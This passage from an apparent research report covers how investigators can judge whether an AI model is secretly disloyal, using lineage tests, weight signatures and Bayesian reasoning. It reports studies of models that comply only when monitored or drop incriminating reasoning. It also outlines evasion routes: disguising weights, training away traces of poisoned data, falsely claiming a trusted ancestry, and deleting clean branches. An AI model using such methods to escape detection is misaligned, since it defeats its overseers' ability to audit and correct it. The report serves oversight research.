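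Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on two collections of published models. One had 10 pretrained models and 100 fine-tuned descendants, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, and the other had 57 pretrained models and 383 descendants, each with less than 1 billion. With 3,000 prompts, the test was right about 90% to 95% of the parents it named and found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false claims, because the test began to detect slight similarities between models that had merely learned similar things.

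The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the claims about the more varied collection were correct. That collection included medical and coding models, and a few general-purpose controls can't show how alike two unrelated medical models are.

The test uses a model's outputs but doesn't require the model to behave well. A loyal descendant and a disloyal one would both finish the sentence about the surgeon much as their parent would, so investigators can get evidence of ancestry without having to discover the model's motives. A model that recognised the test could still change its answers. Nikolić and colleagues assume that whoever modified the model does not know how the test works, and they leave deliberate evasion to later research.

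Output agreement can also mislead when nobody is trying to evade detection. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, show that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant. They instead test for descent using the order of the parent's training data. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from early on, and its descendants keep some of this pattern. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model would not systematically favor the later texts, whatever it was trained on. A correlation between a model's probabilities and the training order is therefore evidence of descent, and the chance of a false alarm can be calculated exactly.

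Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would have arisen by chance at most about once in 100 million trials. But the test requires the developer's record of the training order, so it can't fill gaps in other records if that one is lost.

### What is peculiar to a checkpoint

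Investigators who have the weights of both models can compare them directly. The obvious method treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. This works for ordinary fine-tuned models, but someone could defeat it by shuffling a network's internal units, which rearranges the numbers without changing what the model computes. Thakur and Khoury propose centered residual signatures, which this kind of disguise does not affect.

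A language model processes text through a stack of blocks. Each block takes in a list of d numbers and adds a correction to it. In the part of the block that Thakur and Khoury mainly use, two weight matrices, W_in and W_out, help to compute the correction. Multiplying them gives a square matrix:

M = W_out W_in

Training tends to give M an unusually large component along the identity matrix I, which is the matrix that leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Unrelated networks share this feature, so it says nothing about ancestry. When Thakur and Khoury used it alone to pick out related pairs, they did slightly worse than guessing. They therefore subtract it:

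E = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. What remains, E, is peculiar to the checkpoint. They scale E so that its length is 1 and call the result the block's signature, φ. To compare models A and B, each with L blocks, they pair up the blocks so that the signatures agree as well as possible, and take the average:

lineage score(A, B) = (1/L) Σ φ(block i of A) · φ(matching block of B)

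Two identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Shuffling the internal units changes W_in and W_out in ways that cancel out in M, so the score stays the same. Thakur and Khoury call a model related to a reference model if the two score higher together than the reference model does with any of a set of independently trained models.

In tests on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters, the method scored every related pair higher than every unrelated pair in the same set. Among the language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, for a model that had lost 70% of its weights to pruning, and the highest score for a non-descendant was 0.004.

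They then compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Two close descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996, while CodeLlama, which had much more training after the split, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with matching architecture scored far lower, at most 0.0004 according to the paper's table, although its text gives a ceiling of 0.00005.

This perfect separation rests on few independent cases, because the 52 pairs came from two original networks and the 45 pairs from three. With seven unrelated models for comparison, the method cannot formally establish a chance of error below 1 in 8, however wide the gap in scores. Both models must also have the same number of blocks and the same width. Someone who knows about the score can attack it. In one small network, Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights until the score fell to the level of an unrelated model, which reduced performance by only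 1.5%.

The score is symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same figure as comparing B with A. A score of 0.98 could mean that A is B's parent, child or sibling.

### Which model is the parent

The distance between two sets of weights is also symmetric, so to tell parent from child, investigators need a quantity that training changes in a known direction. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. It proposes that weights grow more varied while a model learns from large, general datasets, and less varied while it specialises. To use the method, investigators must know which kind of training separated the two models, and fine-tuning isn't always specialisation.

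Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the traces of the training data. Fine-tuning on a set of examples makes those examples more probable to the model, and the model's own children inherit part of the increase. For each task, the researchers take example answers and measure how much more probable model m finds them than model f does:

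δ(f → m) = average log-probability under m − average log-probability under f

If f is m's parent, δ should be clearly positive for exactly one task, the one that turned f into m, and close to zero for the others. If f is a more distant ancestor, δ should be positive for two or more. If f is m's descendant, it should be negative for at least one, because f has had training that m lacks. Ogawa and colleagues combine these patterns into one score:

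score(f → m) = largest δ − the larger of (second-largest δ, size of the most negative δ)

Suppose that m learned mathematics and then translation. The figures below are invented to show how the score works.

| Candidate parent f | δ for mathematics | δ for translation | δ for summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics only (true parent) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original base model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
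| Trained on mathematics, then summaries | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Child of m, then trained on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The true parent ranks first only because the gain from mathematics was moderate. If that gain had been 1.2, the base model would have scored 0.7 and ranked first instead. This could easily happen in practice, since Ogawa and colleagues found far larger gains on their mathematics task than on the others.

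Their main method, TRACE-Edge, calculates this score for every ordered pair of models and chooses the family tree with the highest total. A second method, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model has clearly improved over the base model. It then looks for a parent whose list is the child's list minus one task. They tested both methods on 25 family trees of seven or nine models, built from three open base models and seven tasks. They also compared both methods with one based on how often models agree on the next token.

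| Method | Correct parents, using the actual training examples | Correct parents, using similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Output agreement | 62% | 51% |
| Naming the base model every time | 32% | 32% |

Both methods lose much of their advantage without the actual training examples. Without them, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents on the trees built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fewer than it would have found by always naming the base model. The main reason is that the inherited traces fade. The method detected an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases with the actual examples, but in only 11 with similar ones.

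All these figures are for investigators who know the base model and have a complete list of the tasks and every model in the family. When Ogawa and colleagues had to guess which model was the base, they were right for 22 of the 25 trees with the actual examples and for 15 with similar ones. A missing intermediate model would break the rule that a child differs from its parent by one task, and a model merged from two parents doesn't fit into a tree.

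Investigators inside a developer can often do better, because they have the weights. In the same 25 trees, weight distance recovered every link between parent and child, but not its direction, because distance is symmetric. If no model is missing from the set, a single reliably dated checkpoint can be enough to work out every direction if it identifies the oldest model, since all the links lead away from that model.

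### What a match says about loyalty

If a candidate shares ancestry with a corrupted model, its prior probability of being loyal should usually fall, by an amount that depends on when the two lines separated. Suppose investigators give another developer's model a prior of 0.6 because they believe it is unrelated to the corrupted one, but a weight test then shows that the two are related. If the investigators think the model is equally likely to have split off before or after the corruption, and that no corrupted model is loyal, the prior falls to 0.3. If the corruption entered before the split, the candidate also stops counting as a separate root.

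Weight similarity is weak evidence of whether a corruption is present. Fine-tuning changed Nous-Hermes, a public model that Bin Adil and Aamir examined, so little that its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent's, and their tool misclassified it as a converted copy. A short fine-tuning run that planted a secret loyalty might change the weights just as little. A matching hash would rule out any such change. A low score like CodeLlama's is also not evidence that long retraining has removed a bad disposition, since the score measures the shared structure in the weights and not what the model does with it.

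If the weights don't match, the candidate could still have learned from a corrupted model's text. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, students trained from fresh weights to imitate a teacher had an average lineage score of 0.002, no higher than that of unrelated models. Comparing outputs would hardly have exposed them either, because they agreed with their teachers on 79% of next tokens, only 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did. Even if both tests are negative, investigators have to find out where the candidate's training data came from.

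### A claim of clean descent

Suppose a developer has a checkpoint it knows is clean, from week 4 of post-training, and a corrupted final release descended from it. A team offers a third model, X, and says it branched off at week 4 and has had its own fine-tuning since, but no reliable record survives. Before any test, investigators assign a probability of 0.5 to the team's account, 0.4 to X having come from the final release, and 0.1 to X having unrelated weights.

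They compare X with the week 4 checkpoint and get a lineage score of 0.98. X would match if the team's account were true, but also if it came from the corrupted final release, which descends from the same checkpoint. The result rules out only unrelated weights. It raises the probability of the team's account from 0.5 to 0.56 and the probability that X came from the corrupted release from 0.4 to 0.44.

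A more detailed comparison of the weights can distinguish between the two accounts. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the changes made by different fine-tuning runs tend to be nearly at right angles to each other. If X branched off at week 4, its changes since then should have little in common with the changes that produced the final release. If X came from the final release, it should carry all of those changes plus its own. For two sets of changes of equal size, the cosine between X's total change and the final release's change would be about 0.71 if X came from the final release, and about 0 on the team's account.

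However, training on overlapping data can also produce similar changes in separate branches, so a high cosine would not prove that the team was wrong. A low cosine could mislead if X split off between the two known checkpoints. If the corruption came in week 5 and X left the main line in week 6, it would share only two weeks of changes with the final release. The investigators would need the checkpoints from those weeks. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list of candidates, their method assigned 44% of its make-up to a grandparent. The same error here could make X appear to descend directly from the clean week 4 checkpoint when it actually descended through a missing, corrupted one. Very close relatives are hard to separate even when they are all on the list. For some descendants of Mistral 7B, the tool can't distinguish between version 0.1 and version 0.3 as the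 parent.

If the investigators have found the poisoned examples that corrupted the final release, they can test whether X assigns them a higher probability than the week 4 checkpoint does. Ogawa and colleagues missed only 2 of 24 inherited tasks when they used the actual training examples. Their totals also imply that at least 139 of 168 tasks absent from a model's history showed no such increase. At those rates, finding no increase would favour the team's account by about 10 to 1 and raise its probability from 0.56 to about 0.93. If the investigators had only similar examples, the same finding would favour it by less than 2 to 1 and raise its probability to at most 0.70.

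Those rates come from harmless tasks and from models that nobody had tried to disguise. Someone who wanted to make X look clean could train it to assign low probability to the poisoned examples, and the test would then favour the wrong account.

The order of the training data might be harder to hide. If the developer shuffled the data it used after week 4 and logged the order, a model that branched off at week 4 should show no correlation with that order, but a descendant of the final release might. Kuditipudi and colleagues say their test can apply to any phase of training with shuffled data, but their main experiments used the order of pretraining data. Post-training is much shorter, so its traces could be too faint to detect.

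X could have branched off at week 4 and still be disloyal. The first calculation gave an uncorrupted sibling a 0.8 chance of being loyal, so a 0.93 probability that X branched off at week 4 gives it a prior probability of loyalty of about 0.74, compared with 0.44 after the match alone. If the team had trained X on answers from the final release, the account of where X branched off would still be true, but the 0.8 would have to be lower.

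## Combining history with behaviour, and how deception can exploit history

Investigators who get a figure such as 0.74 for model X from its history will usually have some of its conduct to consider as well. They can multiply the two kinds of evidence only if they judge the conduct in the light of the history. With H for the history and E for the conduct:

P(H and E given loyal) / P(H and E given disloyal) = [P(H given loyal) / P(H given disloyal)] × [P(E given loyal and H) / P(E given disloyal and H)]

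The last ratio compares loyal and disloyal instances that share this history, and it can differ a lot from the ratio for instances in general. If the history already includes the conduct, the ratio is 1, because the conduct adds no new evidence. Some histories also make disloyal instances better at passing tests, which brings the ratio for a pass closer to 1.

### When suspicion starts with conduct

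People usually begin to suspect a corruption when they notice odd behaviour. A polemical forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, recalls that GPT-4o began flattering users so much that OpenAI had to withdraw an update. The post attributes this to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In such cases, people look into the model's history to explain behaviour they have already seen.

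Investigators who combine history with behaviour can easily count one fact twice. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.5 that an instance is loyal, then find a lie in its logs that a disloyal instance would be four times as likely to tell as a loyal one. The probability falls to 0.2. The lie also leads them to list the instance's branch as suspect. If they then treat the branch's status as further evidence of the same strength, the probability falls to 0.06, although they have learned nothing new. Lies by other instances of the branch would be new evidence, so the investigators should judge the branch by those instances and count this instance's own lie once.

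The same mistake can favour an instance. The earlier examples gave an uncorrupted sibling branch a 0.8 chance of being loyal. If that figure is the loyalty rate among branches that passed the developer's release tests, it already takes a pass on those tests into account, so the pass is no reason to raise it.

Sometimes developers discover the history first. OpenAI built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some automated graders had seen the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of the models they were scoring. A model that loses marks for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misconduct, but OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

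Here the record was separate from any suspicious conduct, so there was no risk of counting the same evidence twice. But it made later conduct weaker evidence, since a harmless-looking chain of thought from an affected model is now less reassuring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer estimates that OpenAI's tests removed 80% of the worry that the discovery had added about deploying these models. He thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that they learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly alarming. A model might have mentioned such goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, lost marks only in those, and stopped, without changing its score on OpenAI's test. He adds that later models trained on that model's output could inherit the problem.

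### How training changes the value of a test

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, measured how much additional training can help a model pretend. They first trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to pursue the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to know how oversight works. This training included no examples of the model behaving differently when unwatched. They then rewarded the model for following a company's rules in three kinds of task, always in monitored sessions. In one task, the rules told it to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one. The model could read a file that showed whether anyone was monitoring the session.

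Before the reward training, the model followed the sales rules in 10% of monitored sessions and in none of the unmonitored ones. Afterwards, the gap between monitored and unmonitored sessions averaged 95 percentage points over four runs. In the other two tasks, it grew from 18 points to 43 and from 1 point to 61. A model that always followed the rules earned the same reward as one that followed them only when monitored, so the training could not favour the first.

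Suppose an investigator uses one monitored sales session to tell this model from one that always follows the rules. Before the reward training, a pass would have favoured the rule-follower by about 10 to 1. After the training, a pass on the same test would favour the rule-follower by at most 1.05 to 1.

The earlier stages of training mattered too. A control model without the implanted traits went through the same reward training and showed no such split in two of the three tasks. It showed some in the third, which the researchers attribute to following policy, not to reasoning about oversight. But the control had received much less fine-tuning overall, so the traits may not fully explain the difference. The three tasks were also variations on one conflict, and the effect appeared fully in one Qwen model, partly in another and not at all in Nvidia's Nemotron models. The model misbehaved by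 helping customers more than the company wanted, which is much less serious than betrayal. Still, if a branch's records show heavy reward training only in monitored sessions, investigators should give less weight to its good conduct when watched.

Older checkpoints may be worse at recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints. During pretraining, the model hardly ever remarked that it might be in a test. Such remarks became much more common after training on example answers, rarer after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and common again after reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw reasoning about grading and oversight increase in o3 and newer models during training that aimed only at capabilities. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and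 Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. A pass by a checkpoint from before post-training may therefore be better evidence than a pass by its descendants, if the checkpoint is competent enough to take the test. But these studies count what models write, and a model could recognise a test without writing so.

### What an instance says about its origins

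An instance's account of its own ancestry is behaviour, even when it looks like a historical record, and it is often wrong. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, had claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the false claims were hallucinations and didn't reveal copying. The comparison is good evidence against shared weights but weaker evidence against training on another model's text, which comparing outputs can miss, as it did in Thakur and Khoury's experiment.

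Models still claim false identities. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the question of identity inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. The 16 models they tested directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations. Kimi-K2.5 did so in 61% of conversations, and its successor, K2.6, in 11%. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers may have trained the newer versions harder on their identity, but they haven't confirmed this. If so, a correct answer may show only that the developer taught the model what to answer.

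When an instance's account of its lineage agrees with the register, investigators need to know whether the instance had read the register. If it had, the two count as a single source. Investigators who accept the account as evidence of clean descent can't also count it as evidence that the instance is honest, unless they have confirmed the account in some other way.

### From a prior to a decision

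The original three-candidate calculation gave the checkpoint from before post-training a prior of 0.35 on the assumption that its records were accurate. Suppose the investigators now put the probability that its record is false at 0.2, and assume that a false record means a disloyal instance. The prior falls to:

0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28

The assumption is harsh because a clerical error can make a record false. If one in ten instances with a false record were loyal, the figure would be 0.30.

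Next, the checkpoint passes a test that every loyal instance passes and 90% of disloyal ones pass. The probability becomes:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.72 × 0.9) ≈ 0.30

Whether 0.30 is enough depends on the stakes. If p is the probability of loyalty, relying on the instance brings an expected gain of p × benefit and an expected loss of (1 − p) × harm, both compared with not relying on it. The gain is larger only if

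p > harm / (harm + benefit)

If a disloyal instance would do four times as much harm as a loyal one would do good, the threshold is 0.8. The checkpoint is far below that and would need 23 independent passes to exceed it.

History alone leaves all three candidates below the threshold. Even if investigators became certain that the sibling branch had escaped the corruption, its probability of loyalty would be 0.8, which only equals the threshold. Investigators can use the figures from history to decide which candidate to study first, but not to justify trusting any of them with a task at these stakes.

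Investigators can also lower the threshold by limiting the harm. If the checkpoint runs on a machine without network access and people check everything it produces, the possible harm might fall to a quarter of the benefit. The threshold would then be 0.2, and the checkpoint could be used that way at 0.30. But the formula treats each decision separately. If the same weights run in a thousand places, a wrong judgement affects all of them at once, so the harm has to be the total across all of them.

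### Exploiting a rule that trusts lineage

Once people reward a certain ancestry, disloyal instances have a reason to claim it. Suppose that 80% of the instances on a trusted branch state their origin correctly when asked, and only 5% of disloyal instances elsewhere name that branch. An instance on the branch is then 16 times as likely to make the claim as a disloyal instance elsewhere. If the organisation announces that it will trust the branch, and the disloyal instances start making the claim 80% of the time, the claim no longer helps distinguish the two groups. Tampering with the records would make a false claim harder to refute. Because the announcement can itself prompt false claims, investigators should collect accounts of ancestry before anyone knows what they are for.

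An adversary might instead corrupt the branch that people are likely to trust. If investigators always choose the candidate with the highest prior, that candidate is the best target. In the original calculation, the old checkpoint had a prior of 0.35 and the sibling 0.24. If there is more than about a 31% chance that somebody has corrupted the checkpoint for this reason, it drops below the sibling. An attacker who expects investigators to switch could target the sibling, so investigators do better to examine several candidates or choose at random among those with similar priors. A fallback model that the developer is still updating is more exposed to corruption than a stored checkpoint whose hash an outside party holds.

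In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that defenders have an advantage because a disloyal model can preserve its loyalty only by passing it to successors, through their training data, their weights or the instructions that shape them. Defenders know these routes and can monitor them. Kwon adds that this protection fails if the disloyalty has already spread to the models doing the monitoring.

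The third method is to leave only some lineages available. Suppose that three of ten branches are clean, and an adversary deletes two of the clean ones. Investigators who pick a surviving branch at random then have a 1 in 8 chance of getting a clean one, down from 3 in 10, even though every surviving record is true. An adversary who can't delete a branch might discredit it, perhaps by slipping a few poisoned documents into its data log so that cautious investigators discard it themselves. To guard against both, investigators need a list of all the branches that existed before the trouble began, and an explanation for each one that has since disappeared or fallen under suspicion.

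### Deliberate and accidental corruption

A 2026 forum analysis, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, distinguishes the origin of a hidden motive from its goal. An attacker may implant loyalty to a person or an ideology. An accident of training may produce a drive for self-preservation or loyalty to a person, for example if serving the chief executive happened to earn high rewards. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* applies the term "secret loyalty" only to deliberate cases. An instance with an accidental hidden loyalty is just as disloyal by this report's definition, but its history will look different.

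Someone who implants a motive can learn which checks the developer uses and adjust the method until the model passes them. They can prepare poisoned data on computers outside the developer's control, or change the weights in ways that ordinary training never would. The analysis contrasts this with accidental corruption, which nobody tailors to the checks. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' result narrows the contrast, because their reward training unintentionally made a model much better at complying under observation.

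Someone who implants a loyalty has to interfere with the training process from outside, which is likely to leave traces in logs, data, code changes or the weights. The analysis cites an exercise in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. Kwon expects a loyalty that works across many situations to need more data than a simple trigger, which would give investigators more to find. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned data may leave no obvious traces in the finished model, and the slanted prose in *Phantom Transfer* looked ordinary in the data too. The most durable trace may be the log entry showing who added a file.

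A search that finds no traces also changes how likely it is that any corruption was deliberate. Suppose a model is certainly corrupted, deliberate and accidental causes are equally likely, and a search of the logs would find signs of 60% of deliberate corruptions and 10% of accidental ones. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the corruption was deliberate falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. This is a problem for anyone relying on lineage, because an accident spread over a long period of training may leave no clean branch to find.

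When a trace turns up, it can make behavioural tests more useful. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had some success only after they knew which politician the model favoured, and then in at most 17% of attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would expose a model about 84% of the time. Testers could learn whom a model might favour from a log entry that points to a particular employee. They could also pose as that employee, since a model that serves one person needs some way to recognise them.

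Penalties may deter a human attacker who has a career and freedom to lose, but they have no effect on accidental loyalties and perhaps little on a disloyal AI. According to the forum analysis, if accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones will be harder to identify, because a model's odd fondness for an executive would no longer be strong evidence that someone had planted it. A failed attack can also leave the model unsafe, because any hidden goal is a problem for the developer, even one the attacker didn't intend. A botched implant may therefore produce a model that serves neither of them.

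### Excluding candidates and confirming them

One known cause of disloyalty can be enough to rule a candidate out, but confirming its loyalty takes all four premises of the argument from history. In the discounted figures for the old checkpoint, the 0.72 probability of disloyalty has three parts: 0.20 for a false record, 0.24 for a true record with corruption in pretraining, and 0.28 for a clean checkpoint that never learned loyalty. Proof of corrupted pretraining would exclude the checkpoint, but proof that the record was true and the pretraining clean would raise its probability of being loyal only to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.28), or 0.5, because no search of its history can find a cause for its never having learned loyalty.

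Wrongly trusting a disloyal candidate could be disastrous, which is worse than wasting a useful instance by discarding a loyal one. The forum post *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* suggests that a model with a broad secret loyalty may become more responsive to any distant party that can credibly offer it reward, and that removing the loyalty may leave this susceptibility behind. The argument is speculative, but it is another reason to avoid a once-corrupted branch even if retraining seems to have worked.

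Excluding every model exposed to a possible cause of corruption may rule out sound ones, because exposure doesn't always corrupt. For example, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor where 250 succeeded. Most models have also learned from the same public text and from one another's answers, so an investigator who discards every lineage with any suspect ancestor may have no candidate left. Planted evidence works only if investigators exclude models too readily.

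The ceiling of 0.5 could also change, because it rests on a guess that half of all uncorrupted checkpoints of this kind are loyal. If researchers could show that a certain course of post-training produces loyalty 95% of the time, proof of a clean history would put a branch with that training at 0.95, above the threshold of 0.8. Finding the cause of a corruption can also clear some copies while ruling out others. Proof that it came through messages, for example, would clear the isolated copy and rule out the copies that had read the messages and been corrupted by them.

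For now, lineage is better at excluding candidates than at confirming them, mainly because researchers know several ways to make a model disloyal but have not measured how often any training makes one loyal. Exclusions should still be provisional, since the evidence against a branch may prove to be planted or mistaken. Investigators who switch off a suspect branch can bring it back if they keep its weights.
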